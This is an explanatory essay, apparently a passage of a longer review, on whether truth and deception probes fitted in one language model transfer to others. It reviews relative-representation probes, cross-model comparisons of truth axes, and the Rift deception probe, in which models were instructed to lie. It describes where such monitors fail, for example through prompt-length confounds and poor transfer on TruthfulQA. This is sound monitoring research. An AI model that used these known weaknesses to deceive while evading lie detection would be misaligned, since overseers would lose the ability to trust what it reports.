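Suppose a true statement has the activation vector (2, 0) in model A and a false one has (−2, 0). A's truth direction is (1, 0), which gives the true statement a score of 2 and the false one a score of −2. Model B is model A with every activation vector rotated by 90 degrees anticlockwise, so the true statement is at (0, 2) and the false one at (0, −2). In B, A's direction gives both statements a score of 0, which is no better than guessing. A researcher who fits a new direction in B will get (0, 1), which separates the two statements perfectly, so both models have a truth direction even though A's does not work in B.

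But rotation does not change angles. Suppose a reference sentence lies at (2, 1) in A, and so at (−1, 2) in B. In both models, it is 26.6 degrees from the true statement and 153.4 degrees from the false one. A rule that labels a statement true if it lies within 90 degrees of the reference sentence will therefore work in both models.

Real models may differ by more than a rotation. If B also stretched its first axis by a factor of three, the reference sentence would move to (−3, 2) and the angle would grow to 56.3 degrees. Researchers have to measure whether angles agree between separately trained models.

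### What the two convergence hypotheses predict

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, and it is the first of the two hypotheses that Bürger and colleagues cite. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) summarises it as the claim that models converge on a common geometry as they become more capable, so the same examples are similar or different in much the same pattern from model to model. This predicts that the angles between statements should roughly agree across models, and agree better in more capable ones. It does not predict that a raw direction will transfer, because a direction can fail to transfer even between models with exactly the same geometry, as model A's does in model B.

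John Wentworth set out the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). According to the hypothesis, only a small summary of most physical systems matters to things far away from them, and these summaries are the concepts people typically use. A wide variety of cognitive architectures will also learn approximately the same concepts. It is not obvious that a hypothesis about physical systems extends to the truth of a statement, but if it does, capable models should all represent truth somehow. The hypothesis does not cover the coordinates in which a model stores its concepts.

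The results from the six models therefore bear more directly on the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis than on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because testing the latter requires comparing geometry between models. Three preprints from 2026 make such comparisons, but none transfers t_G itself from one model to another.

### Angles to shared questions

Bakker and Louizos, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, use relative representations, a method that Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. They choose 300 questions as reference examples, called anchors, and run them through every model. For each question, they join the activation vectors from all layers, taken just before the model answers, into one long vector, so they do not have to decide which layers correspond. They then describe any new question *x* by its angles to the anchors:

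r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, a₃₀₀)]

This list has 300 entries whatever the size of the model, and each entry is the angle to the same anchor in every model. The researchers train a probe on these lists in one model, freeze it, and apply it to the lists from another. They need to run the anchors through the second model once but need no labels from it.

Another way to move a probe between models is to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes moved this way between two small Pythia models worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those about code and language.

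The tests most closely related to truth use multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and the science set SciQ, each in two-option and four-option versions. One probe predicts which option is correct and another predicts which option the model will choose, but neither classifies a statement as true or false.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, so Bakker and Louizos could also apply an ordinary probe from one directly to the other. Each average they report covers 24 results, from both prediction tasks, all six dataset versions and both directions of transfer. The right-hand column below averages only the 12 results for the correct option.

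| Probe | Mean AUROC, both tasks | Mean AUROC, correct option only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe from the other model | 0.480 | 0.444 |
| Relative probe from the other model | 0.940 | 0.887 |
| Ordinary probe trained on the same model | 0.966 | 0.934 |

The last row averages all six models in the study, not just this pair, so it is only a rough ceiling. The first two rows differ as one would expect from the rotation example. Individual results for direct transfer ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, so the transferred direction sometimes ranked the options largely in reverse.

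A probe trained on one model can work on a closely related one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a base model's probe unchanged to distilled models derived from it, but that probe separates safe from unsafe prompts rather than true from false statements.

### What transfers in the six-model test

Bakker and Louizos then tried all 30 ordered pairs among six chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. These are the results for the correct option in the two-option questions:

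| Dataset | Models' own accuracy | AUROC, relative probe from the same model | AUROC, relative probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 95.8% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| MMLU | 87.4% | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.8% | 0.891 | 0.725 |

One model's probe works almost perfectly in another on datasets where the models usually answer correctly, but much less well on TruthfulQA. Across the 36 combinations of receiving model and dataset, other models' probes worked better where the receiving model was more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

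The probes may transfer because they mostly detect which option the model is about to choose. If A and B are correct equally often, a probe that detected only the model's choice would have an AUROC equal to the model's accuracy, or somewhat higher if it also reflected the model's confidence. On TruthfulQA, this AUROC would be at least 0.688, close to the measured 0.725. Probes trained to predict the model's choice also transferred almost perfectly on every dataset. A probe that detects the model's choice would be little use for detecting lies, because a lie detector has to work when the model's answer differs from what it represents as true.

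Probes trained and tested on the same model did better on TruthfulQA than this explanation allows, with an AUROC of 0.891. They must have detected something beyond the model's choice, perhaps knowledge that the model did not use or cues in the wording of the options. Most of that advantage disappeared when the probes were applied to other models. Transfer failed most clearly on Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 55.8% of the questions correctly. Its own probe worked well, but probes from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.464 on it.

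Transfer also varied with model size. On a larger set of MMLU questions, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. The larger model's probe scored 0.505 on the smaller model, which is close to chance. The Platonic hypothesis predicts more agreement among capable models, but this result would also be expected if transfer depends on the receiving model knowing the answer.

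Low accuracy cannot explain every failure to transfer. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct scored about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, which is near chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.785.

A separate experiment on safety monitoring gives more direct evidence of shared geometry. Bakker and Louizos tried to match anchors in one model to those in another using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance.

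### How truth axes are arranged in 14 small models

Vicidomini, an independent researcher, compared geometry across models without applying one model's probe to another. The July 2026 preprint covers 14 models from six families, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. It also reports the pattern of t_G and t_P in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is further evidence that the pattern recurs, since Bürger and colleagues did not test that family. An axis fitted to affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts but only 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G scored 0.954. The true-minus-false differences for affirmative and negated facts had a cosine of −0.415. If the two differences are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, which accounts for the reversed ranking on negated facts.

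To compare models, Vicidomini sorted affirmative statements from the CounterFact dataset into 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a country's official language. In each model, Vicidomini used 60 pairs of true and false sentences per kind to find the main direction along which the two differ. The cosines between each pair of directions make a table of up to 528 values per model. Rotating a model's activation space does not change these cosines, so one can correlate one model's table with another's.

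All 91 pairs of models had a positive correlation. After a correction for noise, the mean was 0.798, with a range from 0.488 to 0.983. To make the correction, Vicidomini rebuilt each model's table from four different samples of sentences and measured how well the versions correlated with one another. This is the model's reliability, *r*. Even if two models had identical arrangements, noise would limit the expected correlation between their tables to √(r_A r_B), so Vicidomini divides by that ceiling:

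corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r_A r_B)

For example, if two models have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, the ceiling is 0.85, and the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.68 to 0.80. The reliabilities of the 14 models average 0.87, so the mean before correction was probably around 0.7. The correction assumes that the errors in the two tables are independent. Vicidomini also kept only the kinds of fact on which both models' axes had an AUROC above 0.6. For OLMo-2-1B, that left 13 of the 33, so the mean is weak evidence about facts that the models do not know.

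In an early layer, the tables of different models were almost uncorrelated (mean correlation 0.027), so the wording of the sentences alone does not explain the agreement. Later layers must create the shared arrangement.

It is less clear that the arrangement concerns truth. Because all the sentences are affirmative, each axis mixes t_G with t_P and could reflect whether the subject and the answer belong together. Two kinds of fact whose answers are languages might also have similar axes because they share the same words.

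This kind of agreement also doesn't provide a probe that works in a new model. If two models' tables were identical, some rotation would carry all the axes of one model onto those of the other, but the tables agree only in part. Finding the rotation from the axes would also require fitting the axes in both models, which takes true and false sentences that someone has already sorted into pairs.

### A deception probe across model families

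Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, transferred a probe between models, but the probe detected deception rather than truth. Three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under an instruction to lie. Nyoma took activations from a layer 65% of the way through each model, represented each one by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral anchor prompts, and rescaled these values within each model. A probe trained on one model had a mean AUROC of 0.933 on the others.

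All the lies in that test came from the same role-play prompt, so the probe might have learned the prompt's wording. Nyoma therefore added a second prompt, a bluffing game, and tested probes on a different model and a different prompt at once. The mean fell to 0.821. Nyoma reports in one passage that 16 out of 18 transfers between prompts were statistically significant, and in another that all but one were.

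Prompt length is a more serious problem, because the prompts that ask for lies are longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer in the pairings with Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and from Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding itself may have caused this, since Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, but Nyoma does not resolve the question. Nyoma also does not report a length-controlled version of the 0.821.

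Even a clean result would not show that a truth direction transfers. Nyoma defines deception as stating a falsehood while knowing the truth, so a perfect truth probe would flag honest mistakes that a perfect deception probe would not. The probe in *Rift* could also be detecting the prompt's request to mislead someone, which is present in both the role-play and the bluffing game. Unlike Bürger and colleagues, Nyoma reports no test of the transferred probes on honest replies from a model with a reason to lie.

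### Could shared training data explain the agreement?

The models in all three preprints learned largely from human-written text, much of it probably from the same websites. Similar training text could produce similar angles between questions and similar arrangements of facts, even if systems trained on other material would represent truth quite differently. The chat models in *Rift* may also have learned from similar examples of role-play.

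Vicidomini tested a narrower explanation, that the models got their arrangement through distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B were not distilled, yet on average they agreed with the other models more closely than the distilled models (Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama models) did. This is evidence against the explanation that the agreement comes from a common teacher. Common training data could still explain it, since both OLMo and TinyLlama learned largely from web text.

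A shared origin does not guarantee transfer either. According to Vicidomini, Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1 and then distilling it. When Bakker and Louizos moved a probe from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B, the probe still performed near chance on TruthfulQA.

The reason models agree may not matter to a developer who wants to reuse a probe, as long as new models are still trained on similar text. It matters much more for the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, which is about a wide variety of cognitive architectures, whereas all of these systems are language models. A better test would compare models trained on collections of text with little overlap, which none of the three preprints does.
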